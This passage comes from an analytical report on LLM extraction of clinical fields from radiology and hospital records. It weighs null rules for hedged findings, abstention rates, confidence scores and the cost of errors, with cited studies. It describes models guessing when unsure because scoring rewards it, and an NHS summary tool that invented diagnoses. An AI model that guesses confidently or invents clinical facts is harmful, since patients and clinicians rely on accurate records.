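Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, had two Claude models use hospital records to answer questions from a US registry of heart procedures. Sonnet 4.6 answered the more complex questions, and the older Haiku 3.5 answered the simpler ones. In every prompt, the researchers instructed the model to answer when confident and decline otherwise. The main test covered 25 patients and 4,214 answers. Two certified abstractors, the staff who normally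 fill in these forms, had independently answered the same questions and agreed on about 98% of them.

The models declined 43 times, or 1%, and gave wrong answers about 9% of the time.

The abstractors sorted the questions into six categories by how much clinical reasoning they required. Accuracy averaged 96.1% on the simplest category, which included whether a patient had received a certain drug, and 62.0% on event timing, such as when the patient arrived. The models declined to answer only 0.2% of the simplest questions and 4.9% of the timing questions. They declined more often where they were more often wrong, but far too rarely for that to help much.

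The models were less than 80% accurate on 18 questions. The published rates imply that they gave about 157 wrong answers to these questions and declined to answer 11 times. They never declined on 14 of the 18. When asked the reason for the visit to the catheter lab, they answered for all 25 patients and were correct for 3 of them.

The null rule worked as intended on one question, about planned bypass surgery. The models left the field empty for 6 of 24 patients and were right about 17 of the other 18.

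The question closest to a hedged finding was whether the patient had ever had a heart attack. The answers were wrong for 8 of 25 patients, with no abstentions. Matheson and colleagues link the difficulty to heart attacks that only the patient had reported and to signs of uncertain age on heart tracings.

These figures are rough, because the study had only 25 patients and the timing category had only four questions with enough answers to analyse. All four authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Two work for Carta Healthcare, which ran the study and whose abstractors produced the reference answers, and the other two advise it.

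The instruction also told the model to decline when its own confidence was low, not when the radiologist hedged. Spotting the word "likely" should be easier for a model than detecting its own errors. The study is therefore good evidence that "decline when unsure" isn't enough, but weaker evidence that "return null for these words" would fail as badly.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because their training and developers' tests reward guessing. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains.

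The incentive changes if wrong answers cost something. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and an abstention earns 0. With a probability p of being right, guessing pays only when:

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, want developers to change how they score the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards. They think adding separate tests for invented answers won't be enough.

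A hospital can create the same incentive by accident. Suppose it compares prompts using a reference that allows only yes and no, like the one in Basel, and 70% of its "likely" findings are yes in that reference. A prompt that turns "likely" into yes would score 0.7 points on average for each of these fields, while one that returns null would score nothing if the hospital counts nulls as wrong. The hospital would then choose the prompt that ignores hedges, even if it had wanted a null rule. To avoid this, the reference has to list null as the correct answer for hedged fields.

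Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the general-knowledge questions it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

### Questions that the report doesn't answer

*Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (Sinha and McDonald, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake by giving 13 models the 614 test questions from the RadQA dataset. Physicians had written the questions from the referral, which gives the reason for the scan, without seeing the report, so 154 of the questions had no answer in the reports. For each question, the model had to copy the shortest passage that answered it or mark the question unanswerable.

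Sinha and McDonald, who work at the laboratory company Labcorp, report two rates:

- The false-answer rate is the share of the 154 unanswerable questions that the model answered anyway.
- The over-abstention rate is the share of the 460 answerable questions that it declined.

Without examples in the prompt, the false-answer rate ranged from 11.7% to 26.0% and the over-abstention rate from 5.7% to 20.2%. Six of the models show the range:

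| Model | False-answer rate | Over-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.7% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 18.2% | 20.2% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 13.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 declined almost the same share of answerable questions, but DeepSeek answered more than twice as many of the unanswerable ones, so Sonnet was better at telling the two kinds apart. Opus 5 declined both kinds less often than Sonnet did, so those two models seem to differ more in how readily they answer.

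The usual RadQA score hides these differences because it combines the decision to answer with the quality of the answer. Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 4 Maverick were only 0.007 apart on that score, yet Maverick gave nearly twice as many false answers. Models also didn't give fewer false answers on the reports where they were better at finding the right passage, although the measure was noisy and could have missed a modest link. A hospital that picks a model by overall accuracy may therefore get one that rarely leaves a field empty when it should.

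### Adding an unanswerable example

Designers often put worked examples in prompts. Sinha and McDonald started with two answerable questions and then added one with no answer. It asked about gallbladder stones, but the report described a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed. Their explanation in the prompt was that the report didn't mention the information.

With the extra example, the average false-answer rate fell from 17.1% to 14.3%, and the average over-abstention rate rose from 10.5% to 14.2%. Over-abstention went up in 12 of the 13 models, while false answers went down in only 7. LLaMA 4 Scout accounted for 34 of the net drop of 55 false answers.

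The models also withdrew 272 answers to questions that the reports did answer. About three-quarters of these had been good, scoring at least 0.5 out of 1 for overlap with the reference answer. The models therefore lost nearly four good answers for each net false answer removed. Before the change, the withdrawn answers had averaged 0.70 and the kept answers 0.75, a difference that could be due to chance. The example made the models abstain more often, but not noticeably more selectively.

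Whether that is a bad trade depends partly on how many fields should be empty. A quarter of the RadQA questions had no answer, while 86.4% of the fields were properly empty in the Portuguese heart reports that Morgado and colleagues studied. If the average changes in the two rates held in those reports, 1,000 fields would have about 24 fewer false answers and 5 more over-abstentions. The rates might well differ on another task, and Sinha and McDonald tested just one unanswerable example, so a designer should measure both rates again after any change to the prompt.

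### Checking an answer against other models

Sinha and McDonald got a better trade-off from what they call a consensus gate. The gate keeps a model's answer if enough of the other 12 models also answered the question, whatever their answers were. Otherwise it replaces the answer with an abstention. They set the required number using a random half of the reports, measured the effect on the other half, and repeated this 200 times.

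In the test without examples, the gate lowered the false-answer rate by 4 percentage points on average and raised over-abstention by only 1 point. Most of the benefit went to the models that gave the most false answers, such as DeepSeek, whose rate fell by about 14 points. Once the prompt included the unanswerable example, the gate lowered the average rate by only about 1 point, because the models were already abstaining more. The gate also takes a lot of computation, with 13 model calls per question.

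RadQA's unanswerable questions test how models handle information missing from the report, so they don't show how models handle hedged findings. In the invented CT report, a question about the adrenal nodule would be unanswerable. A question about liver metastases has an answer, "Likely liver metastasis", so a model that declined to answer would add to the over-abstention rate, even though a null rule for hedges would make that abstention correct. All 13 models would probably find the sentence and answer, so the consensus gate would keep the answer rather than leave the field empty.

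### A confidence score for each field

A system that empties fields when the model's confidence is low needs a way to measure that confidence. An LLM writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Earlier methods estimated confidence from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. *CeRTS* (Schimmelpfennig, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2025) also uses the answers the model could have written.

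JSON restricts what may come next, so after `"liver_metastasis":` the model has only a few likely continuations, and software can follow each one and compare their probabilities. For the invented report, it might find (with made-up numbers) 70% for "yes", 25% for null and 5% for "no". A designer could then keep only values with a probability above, say, 90%.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the method with eight open models on the discharge summaries of lung cancer patients. It separated correct from incorrect values better than the previous leading method with every model, and its scores matched accuracy better with most of them. It did poorly with DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers attribute this to the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. Once the reasoning reaches "yes", the model will probably write "yes" with near certainty, however doubtful the reasoning was. The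 method may also work less well with the many newer models that reason first.

Such a score measures the model's uncertainty, not the radiologist's. But if the prompt has a null rule, a split between "yes" and null could be a useful warning that the model is unsure whether the rule applies.

### Confidence and ambiguity as separate scores

In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate model uncertainty from report uncertainty in the prompt. They used the open model Llama 3.3 70B to extract from coronary CT reports how narrowed each heart artery was, on a six-step scale from no narrowing to complete blockage.

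The prompt also requires two ratings from 0 to 1. The first is the model's confidence that it chose the right category, and the second is how far the text allows several reasonable readings, regardless of that confidence. The prompt states that "confidence and source ambiguity are distinct" and explains why they can differ. For example, a fixed rule assigns "mild to moderate" narrowing to the mild category, so the confidence rating can be high even though the radiologist gave a range.

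Radiologists independently read the reports for 1,077 arteries, and the model disagreed with them on 110. Nearly all of these errors were off by one category. The team then tested which signals were linked to errors, after allowing for the severity of the narrowing, the amount of calcium and which artery it was. They measured each signal by its odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of an error rise when uncertainty goes up by one standard deviation:

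| Signal | Odds ratio for an error |
|---|---|
| Gap between the two most probable tokens | 4.15 |
| The model's confidence rating | 1.62 |
| The model's ambiguity rating | 1.44 |

The token gap is taken from the point in the answer where the model's confidence was lowest. Alone, it predicted errors poorly, with an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.73 for each of the two ratings. It outperformed them only when combined with the facts about the artery. It also requires token probabilities, which may not be available from a hosted model.

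Emptying every field in the more uncertain half, judged by the token gap alone, would remove 69 of the 110 errors but also about 469 correct values, nearly seven for each error. That would be a poor rule for leaving fields empty, although the token gap could help a hospital decide which fields to check first.

The ambiguity rating is the closest these studies come to measuring hedging, but the team didn't compare it with how ambiguous human readers found the reports. It predicted extraction errors about as well as the confidence rating did, so it isn't clear whether the model distinguished ambiguity from confidence.

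None of the signals was much use for judging the patient's actual condition. The team compared the CT findings for 1,641 arteries with later angiography, in which doctors inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays. In 29% of the arteries, the two tests disagreed on whether there was a serious blockage. Adding the ambiguity rating to the facts about the artery raised the AUC for predicting these disagreements by only 0.012. In a smaller group of 138 arteries that the radiologists had also read, the tests disagreed on 42, and the model had extracted 38 of those correctly from the CT report. Leaving fields empty when confidence is low can therefore prevent some misreadings of the report, but it can't keep out most findings that the report itself got wrong.

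### Second looks at uncertain "no" answers

A low score can trigger another look at the text instead of leaving the field empty. Hooman, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tried this in *VERGE* with a system that searches clinic notes for six symptoms of bowel cancer and for a family history of it. The system runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A clinician had labelled 4,033 combinations of note and finding as yes or no.

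The researchers calculated the entropy of the model's original yes-or-no decision:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 1 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely and close to 0 when one of them is nearly certain. They then reviewed 571 high-entropy "no" answers, expecting to find missed symptoms.

Of the 571 high-entropy "no" answers, 53 (9.3%) were misses. The review recovered 5 of these but turned 35 correct "no" answers into false positives. The published totals imply that about 6% of all the system's "no" answers were misses, so a high-entropy "no" was only about one and a half times as likely to be wrong as an average one. Around three-quarters of all misses were outside the high-entropy group.

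Hooman and colleagues conclude that high entropy points to ambiguous notes more than to errors. When they read the misses, they found notes that contradicted themselves, for instance by describing a symptom early on and later reporting that it had gone. Setting all 571 fields to null would have removed 518 correct answers along with 53 wrong ones. Fields from ambiguous notes should perhaps stay empty, but nobody had labelled which notes were ambiguous.

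The system's ordinary checks did much better. For each "yes", the system first tests whether the quoted evidence is in the note. The model then judges whether the evidence supports that particular finding and whether the note asserts it. If the evidence fails, the system tries to correct the answer and checks it again, up to five times. These checks, together with a search for evidence against each "no", raised PPV from 76.4% to 84.9%, while sensitivity barely changed, from 70.5% to 70.2%. The system sent only 61 answers, or 1.5%, to a person.

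Most of the problems it caught involved real quotations. Of the 367 answers it flagged for correction, 222 failed the check on meaning, while only 8 had a quotation that wasn't in the note. In one case the model recorded abdominal pain but quoted a sentence about rectal bleeding. This is more evidence that a null rule needs a check on both whether the quotation exists and what it means.

### What a prompt can secure

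A prompt can specify which hedges the model should treat as missing, and it can change how often the model abstains, as the gallbladder example did.

The missing-value default can't guarantee that the extra nulls fall on hedged fields, or that the model notices every hedge. GPT-4o had explicit instructions to mark hedged findings on limb X-rays as uncertain and still missed 38% of them. The models that Du and colleagues told to keep hedges in summaries also often dropped them. Newer models may do better, but a hospital can't assume that from their scores on other tasks.

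Code can do part of this work by searching the sentence around the quotation for hedges. The system then no longer depends on the model to obey the rule, only to quote the right passage. It may also leave some fields empty that should be filled, by treating habitual phrases such as "no definite" as hedges.

Confidence scores are better for choosing which fields a person should check. A hospital could use them alongside the rule for hedges, but they can't replace it.

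### A test on hedged fields

In a direct test, people would first label every field in a set of reports as one of four types: stated as present, ruled out, hedged or not mentioned. The model would then extract the fields under a rule to return null for hedged findings, and researchers would count the nulls of each type. The share of hedged fields returned as null would show how often the model follows the rule, while the share of definite fields (those stated as present or ruled out) returned as null would show how much good data is lost under it.

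The same test should include pairs of reports that differ only in the hedge, such as "Likely liver metastasis" and "Liver metastasis". A model that follows the rule returns null for the first and yes for the second. If it returns null for both, something other than the hedge is causing the abstention. If it returns yes for both, the hedge is not affecting its output.

If a model leaves hedged fields empty about 80% of the time, roughly 250 hedged fields are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points. About 15% of findings were hedged in the chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied, so a random sample would need about 1,700 findings to include that many. Researchers could read fewer by picking reports that contain hedges, because they calculate the rates for hedged and unhedged findings separately.

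The researchers should then repeat the extraction with a prompt that asks for "uncertain" instead of null. The model might find more hedges that way, because "uncertain" describes what the radiologist wrote, while null also covers findings the report never mentions. If it does, a hospital that wants empty fields should have the model answer "uncertain" and then use code to change that value to null.

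## Which error costs more

Even a model that followed a null rule perfectly would help only if null was the right choice. That depends on how likely the hedged finding is to be real and how much harm a wrong yes, a wrong no and an empty field would each do.

The engineer C. K. Chow showed how to make this kind of choice in papers from 1957 and 1970 on machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. Chow's machine rejected a character whenever guessing would cause a greater average loss than rejecting it, and a null for a hedged finding is the same kind of rejection.

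### The cost of each answer

Let p be the probability that the finding is real. A wrong yes costs C_FP, a wrong no costs C_FN, and a null costs d whether the finding is real or not. Correct answers cost nothing. The average cost of each answer is then:

- Yes: (1 − p) × C_FP
- No: p × C_FN
- Null: d

A null is cheaper than yes when d is less than (1 − p) × C_FP, and cheaper than no when d is less than p × C_FN. Solving both for p shows that null is the cheapest answer when:

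d / C_FN < p < 1 − d / C_FP

The answer with the lowest expected loss is no below this range and yes above it. Chow assumed that both errors were equally serious. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the limits of the range when one error is more serious than the other.

The range exists only if its lower limit is below its upper limit, which requires:

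d < (C_FP × C_FN) / (C_FP + C_FN)

Pietraszek (2005) derived this condition in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*. If a null costs more than the condition allows, it is never the best answer, and the designer should record yes when p is above C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN) and no otherwise. The three costs can be in staff minutes, money or any other unit, as long as they all use the same one.

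Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and order a test in between. Returning a null is like ordering the test, because it helps only if someone then gets the missing information.

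### Three sets of costs

Suppose that a null costs 1, that "likely" findings are real 80% of the time, and that "possible" ones are real 30% of the time. These percentages are only assumptions, since no universal figure exists for either word. The best answer then depends on the costs of the two errors:

| Wrong yes | Wrong no | Null is cheapest for p between | "Likely" (0.8) | "Possible" (0.3) |
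|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 and 0.9 | null | no |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 and 0.5 | yes | null |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 and 0.9 | null | null |

In the first row, recording "likely" as yes costs 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, recording it as no costs 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and recording it as null costs 1. For "possible", the same calculation gives 7 for yes, 0.6 for no and 1 for null.

If the penalty for a null in the first row were 2, it would exceed Pietraszek's limit of about 1.67, and a null would never be worth using. The answer with the lowest expected penalty for "likely" would then be no, although 80% of those findings are real, because the penalty for a wrong yes is five times that for a wrong no.

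Only the third row supports recording null for every hedge. That rule is right for both words only if a null is less than 30% as harmful as a wrong no and less than 20% as harmful as a wrong yes. Weaker hedges make the first condition stricter. If findings described with "cannot exclude" were real only 5% of the time, a null would have to be less than 5% as harmful as a wrong no to be a better choice than recording no.

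The exact probability matters only near the limits. In the third row, null is the best answer for "likely" whether those findings are real 60% or 85% of the time. The hospital can also use the formula when radiologists differ. If the record doesn't show who wrote "likely", the hospital can use the average probability, because the expected cost of a yes or a no is linear in p. If the record does show who wrote it, the hospital can get better results by using a separate probability for each radiologist.

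### When nobody checks the null

The formula assigns a null the same penalty whether or not the finding is real. Pietraszek points out that this fits cases where a person investigates each undecided item, which takes the same effort whatever the answer.

If nobody investigates, a null does more harm when the finding is real. Let d₁ be the cost of a null for a real finding and d₀ the cost for one that isn't. Pietraszek's general condition for a null to be worthwhile at some probability then becomes:

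d₁ / C_FN + d₀ / C_FP < 1

If everyone who uses the database treats a null as a no, a null for a real metastasis costs as much as a wrong no (d₁ = C_FN), and a null for a harmless cyst costs nothing. The sum is then exactly 1, so the null has no advantage. An empty field is therefore safer than a wrong one only if someone treats the empty field differently from a no.

Even when staff do check, the hospital may struggle to estimate d. In Pietraszek's simulations, the cost assigned to undecided cases strongly affected how many the program left undecided. One of Pietraszek's alternatives is to cap the share of undecided cases and minimise the cost of errors among the rest. For example, if staff can check 50 of the 1,000 fields that arrive each day, no more than 5% should be null.

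If staff time is limited, the hospital should check "possible" findings before "likely" ones, because a null avoids a larger average penalty there. When both errors carry a penalty of 10, the best definite answer has an average penalty of 3 for "possible" and 2 for "likely".

### Counting "maybe" as yes or no at UCLA

In *Automated Extraction of Unstructured Post-SBRT Toxicity Data from Radiology Reports*, Pijanowski, Mezgueldi and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of coding hedged findings at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Their patients had lung cancer treated with stereotactic body radiotherapy (SBRT), which aims a high dose of radiation at a tumour from several directions. The researchers used Llama 3.3 70B to determine from follow-up scan reports whether the cancer had progressed. Locoregional progression meant growth at the treated site or spread within the same lung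 or to nearby lymph nodes. Distant progression meant spread to the other lung or elsewhere in the body.

The model could answer yes, no or maybe. The team's rulebook counted "likely", "probably" and "suspicious for" as yes, "possibly" and "may represent" as maybe, and "unlikely" as no. A medical physicist, a graduate student and a data analyst graded 100 test reports under the same rules without seeing the model's answers, and the majority grade became the reference. The team then scored the model twice, once with every "maybe" converted to no and once with every "maybe" converted to yes:

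| Progression | "Maybe" counted as | Positive reports in the reference | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locoregional | no | 13 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Locoregional | yes | 22 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Distant | no | 4 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Distant | yes | 8 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

On these figures, counting "maybe" as no looks better for locoregional progression, and counting it as yes looks better for distant progression. Pijanowski and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on how people will use the data. They suggest that the difference arises because radiotherapy causes harmless changes around the treated site, which radiologists often describe in hedged terms. If that is right, a "maybe" near the treated site is less likely to be cancer than a "maybe" elsewhere, so the better choice could differ between the two even if each type of error were equally harmful in both.

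The scores don't show which conversion is better, though, because the team converted the reference labels along with the model's answers. Counting more answers as yes can't lower sensitivity against a fixed reference, but here sensitivity for locoregional progression fell from 1.00 to 0.91. When "maybe" counts as yes, the model has to find reports that only raise the possibility of progression, in addition to those that describe it as at least likely, which it has to find under either conversion. Neither score measures whether the cancer had actually progressed, and how serious an error is usually depends on that.

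The sensitivity of 0.50 is also based on only four positive reports, of which the model found two, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. The model must have answered "maybe" for the other two rather than overlooking them, because it found all eight positive reports when "maybe" counted as yes.

Some kappa values differ between the paper's text and its table. For distant progression with "maybe" counted as no, kappa is 0.70 in the text and 0.56 in the table. For rib fractures caused by radiation, the values are 0.80 and 0.88, respectively. Recalculating them from the other published figures gives the table's values.

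The same figures roughly indicate what would have happened if the team had converted every "maybe" to null. For locoregional progression, they imply that the model answered "maybe" for 20 reports and the graders for nine, with only six or seven reports in common. The graders had marked the model's other 13 or 14 "maybe" reports as no. About two-thirds of the nulls would therefore have been in fields that the graders considered clear, which would be acceptable only if checking a null took little effort.

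### Harm from missed findings

A hedged finding can be the first sign of a serious illness. *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes a 76-year-old woman who went to hospital with chest pain in July 2017. Doctors treated her for a heart attack and sent her home. Six days later, a radiologist reported that her chest X-ray showed an opacity that "may represent a right lung base mass".

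An emergency consultant emailed the finding to the patient's cardiologist, who opened the message but didn't remember reading it. A letter to the cardiologist and her GP never reached them. Nobody followed up the finding until she saw her GP almost three months later. A CT scan then showed cancer in both lungs, and she died in January 2018.

The hospital's review concluded that she probably wouldn't have been fit enough for curative treatment even if doctors had acted sooner. Earlier care might have eased her symptoms or extended her life modestly. The failure had nothing to do with data extraction, but the UCLA rulebook counts the radiologist's phrase as "maybe". A system that used those rules and converted "maybe" to "no" would have recorded that she had no mass.

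HSIB also found 41 serious incidents between April 2017 and mid-May 2018 in which patients were diagnosed with lung cancer late because nobody acted on a scan. Over two years, the NHS paid more than £2.5 million to settle claims caused mainly by failure to act on abnormal results.

Scoop's *System Failed To Support Clinicians In Timely Follow-up Of MRI Results* describes a similar case in New Zealand with a stronger hedge. A hospital discharged a woman in her seventies with a diagnosis of sciatica after an informal reading of her MRI found nothing sinister. The formal report several days later described probable metastatic disease, but clinicians did not follow it up in time.

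### Harm from wrong diagnoses

A wrong yes can also reach people who don't know how it got into the record. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but a summary by an AI tool called Annie instead listed type 2 diabetes, several medications and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease".

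A staff member had noticed the mistakes but accidentally saved the uncorrected version. The man found out when a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. Annie had invented the diagnoses rather than overstated a hedged finding, so the case shows only what can happen once a false diagnosis is in the record.

The man came to little harm, but other patients have fared worse. Campbell (2025) reports on a survey of 1,800 adults by Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, in which 23% had found mistakes or missing details in their records. Some were minor, such as a missing date of birth. But some records listed illnesses the patients had never had, and mistakes had led to patients being refused care or taking medication they didn't need.

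Wrong diagnoses can also take a lot of work to correct. Pulse reported that NHS England planned to recall 55,000 people after faulty laboratory machines led doctors to wrongly diagnose some people with diabetes or pre-diabetes. Some patients had already taken medication they didn't need.

AI tools can make both kinds of error. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* covers a Healthwatch England warning about software that writes up medical consultations. One tool replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one, and another left out a consultant's instruction to get a repeat prescription.

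A designer can't work out from these cases how many wrong diagnoses are as bad as one missed cancer, because investigators and journalists tend to pick serious or striking cases, and nobody has counted the harmless errors of either kind. Still, missing a treatable cancer is clearly worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If a wrong diagnosis leads to surgery or months of medication, the difference is much smaller.

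### Costs in four uses

The same hedged finding can need a different answer in each use of the data. The costs in this table are invented, with the cost of a null that someone checks set at 1:

| Use | Wrong yes | Wrong no | "Likely" (0.8) | "Possible" (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research cohort | 10 | 2 | null | no |
| Trial pre-screening | 1 | 5 | yes | yes |
| Follow-up alert | 1 | 100 | yes | yes |
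| Problem list | 20 | 50 | null | null |

**Research cohort.** A researcher who wants to study patients with liver metastases can usually do without some of them, but including patients who don't have the disease weakens the results. Morgado and colleagues similarly considered an invented value worse than a missed one for heart measurements. If the researcher instead wants to know how common metastases are, missed cases matter much more, and leaving out the hedged ones could bias the estimate.

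**Trial pre-screening.** Software looks for patients who might qualify for a clinical trial, and staff check the records of those it finds. If the trial requires a liver metastasis, a wrong yes and a null each add one record to check, so a null has no advantage over yes. A wrong no is worse because the patient may never hear about the trial.

The penalties swap if the trial excludes patients with liver metastases. A wrong "yes" then removes someone who could have taken part, while a wrong "no" only leads to an extra check. With a penalty of 5 for a wrong "yes" and 1 for a wrong "no", answering "no" has the lower expected penalty for both "likely" and "possible", and it keeps the patient on the list. A hospital running both trials would need opposite answers for the same sentence, which is another reason to store the hedge.

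**Follow-up alert.** A hospital can use software to find reports of suspected cancer and check that someone has acted on them. Hirakawa, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) built a model for this in Tokyo, described in *Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Extracting Pretreatment Pancreatic Cancer*. They counted suspected untreated cancers together with definite ones and chose the version that found the most of them. They considered missed cases a significant clinical risk because the cancer could grow until it was inoperable.

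The model found 116 of the 126 reports of untreated cancer in the test and raised 4 false alarms among the other 252. With a much lower cut-off for the model's probability, it would have found 121 and raised 12 false alarms. Untreated cancer was far more common in the test than it would be in ordinary practice. If 1 in 100 reports described one, the lower cut-off would add about 80 false alarms for each extra cancer it found.

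That may still be worthwhile. The human readers in the study took 7 to 13 seconds per report, so someone could read 80 false alarms in about 10 to 17 minutes. Hirakawa and colleagues think the cut-off, a probability of 0.001, is probably too low for clinical use. They also chose it using the same reports they tested it on, so it might do worse on new ones.

An unread null is especially harmful in an alert system. With the costs in the table, sending an alert for a "possible" cancer has an average cost of 0.7. If the software records null instead and nobody reads it, the average cost is 30.

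Both errors can be serious in the problem list, the list of current diagnoses that doctors consult when they treat a patient. A wrong yes for liver metastasis could lead a doctor to rule out surgery that might cure the patient's original cancer, and a wrong no could delay treatment. With the costs in the table, null is the best answer for both hedges if someone checks it soon.

On an ordinary problem list, however, a null would be a missing line. A doctor who doesn't see a metastasis on the list will probably assume the patient doesn't have one. An entry such as "suspected liver metastasis, awaiting biopsy" avoids both a false diagnosis and a false reassurance, and it shows the doctor what still needs checking.

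## What happens to the empty fields

Whether a null does less harm than a wrong value depends on what people do with the null. They may treat it as a no, drop the patient from the analysis, or send the case to someone who looks up the answer. Designers who choose null usually expect someone to look up the answer, but they rarely control what later users do.

### One thousand reports

Suppose a hospital extracts the liver metastasis field from 1,000 CT reports, and follow-up later shows which patients had a metastasis. The numbers are invented:

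| Wording in the report | Reports | Patients with a metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100 | 100 |
| "Likely" | 100 | 80 |
| "Possible" | 100 | 30 |
| Ruled out | 700 | 0 |

In total, 210 patients had a metastasis, so the true share is 21%. If the system returns null for both hedges, 200 fields are empty. The share that the hospital calculates depends on how it handles them:

| Handling of hedged findings | Calculated share | Sensitivity | PPV |
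|---|---|---|---|
| Null, then read as no | 10% | 48% | 100% |
| Null, then dropped | 12.5% | – | – |
| "Likely" as yes, "possible" as no | 20% | 86% | 90% |
| Both as yes | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Null, then settled by follow-up | 21% | 100% | 100% |

Counting the nulls as "no" misses 110 of the 210 metastases. Recording only "likely" as "yes" gives almost the right share, but this is partly luck, because its 20 false positives offset most of its 30 misses.

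Dropping the empty fields leaves 100 metastases among 800 patients, or 12.5%. This rate is too low because 55% of the dropped patients had a metastasis. Statistical software can instead fill the gaps with estimates based on the other patients, which is called imputation. Giving the 200 missing patients the same 12.5% risk would produce 12.5% again. Imputation would help only if the software had other information, such as blood tests, that distinguished patients with hedged findings from the rest. Huang and colleagues avoid both methods by giving missing variables no weight.

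Dropping hedged reports doesn't always make a disease look rarer. In the Bangkok appendicitis study by Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues, 40.0% of the 983 patients had appendicitis. Counting hedged reports as negative would give an estimate of 35.8%, dropping them would give 42.4%, and counting them as positive would give 51.3%. Dropping them comes closest because patients with hedged reports had appendicitis almost as often as patients overall. A hospital that has only the extracted fields can't tell whether its data more closely resemble the Bangkok reports or the invented ones.

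### Early disease, small lesions and poor images

Dropping patients is safest when their values are missing completely at random, for example because a computer fault deleted 200 reports regardless of content. Values are missing not at random when their absence depends on the true value, or on something unrecorded that is related to it. Nulls for hedged findings are usually of this kind, because radiologists hedge more when a finding is hard to see or classify.

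*RECIST 1.1 and lesion selection*, an article on measuring tumours in cancer trials, lists reasons why a lesion can be equivocal, including small size, poor image quality, movement during the scan and a lack of contrast dye. The radiologist may also have no earlier scan for comparison, so can't tell whether the lesion is new or an old scar. A patient's first scan may therefore be especially likely to produce a null.

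The Bangkok study shows that hedging can be related to disease severity. After two radiologists reread the hedged reports, 119 remained uncertain, and 53 of those patients had appendicitis. Seven of the 53 (13%) had complicated appendicitis (gangrene, perforation or an abscess), compared with 123 (37%) of the 335 patients with appendicitis and a positive report. The median width of the appendix was 8 mm in the uncertain reports and 12 mm in the positive ones.

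A researcher who studied only the positive reports would therefore conclude that 37% of appendicitis cases are complicated, when the true figure in this hospital was 33%. Similarly, if radiologists hedge more about small metastases, a cancer survival study that includes only definite ones will start with sicker patients and underestimate survival among everyone with the disease.

*Diagnostic Performance of EUS-Guided Sampling in Indeterminate Radiological Diagnosis of Pancreatic Disease* also found that lesions without a clear diagnosis on imaging were smaller, with a median size of 26 mm, compared with 40 mm for those that radiologists had diagnosed with high confidence. But most of the unclear lesions were in lymph nodes and most of the others were in the pancreas, so the organ may explain much of the difference.

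### Patients with more empty fields

Hedging also varies with the patient and the timing of the scan. *GS-BrainText* (Alex, Grover and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 8,511 brain scan reports from Scotland. Earlier work on some of these reports found phrases such as "this may possibly be an ischaemic infarct" more often in patients under 50 than in those over 70. Radiologists expect ischaemic infarcts, which are areas of tissue killed by a blocked artery, less often in younger people.

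That difference makes extraction less accurate for younger patients. *Understanding the performance and reliability of NLP tools* compared four extraction tools on Scottish brain scan reports. Many of their false positives for stroke came from phrases like "may be an old infarct", which human annotators usually marked as not present. A second version of one tool, which took uncertain findings into account, had an F1 of 80 for stroke in patients under 50, compared with 92 for the original version. In patients over 70, the gap was only 6 points.

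Hwang, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *Factors contributing to uncertainty in paediatric abdominal ultrasound reports*, studied 1,006 children at an emergency department in Seoul. Specialists did the scans during working hours, and trainees did them at night and on holidays. About 36% of the trainees' reports were uncertain, compared with 12% of the specialists'. The odds of an uncertain report were also 1.66 times as high for children who were overweight or obese.

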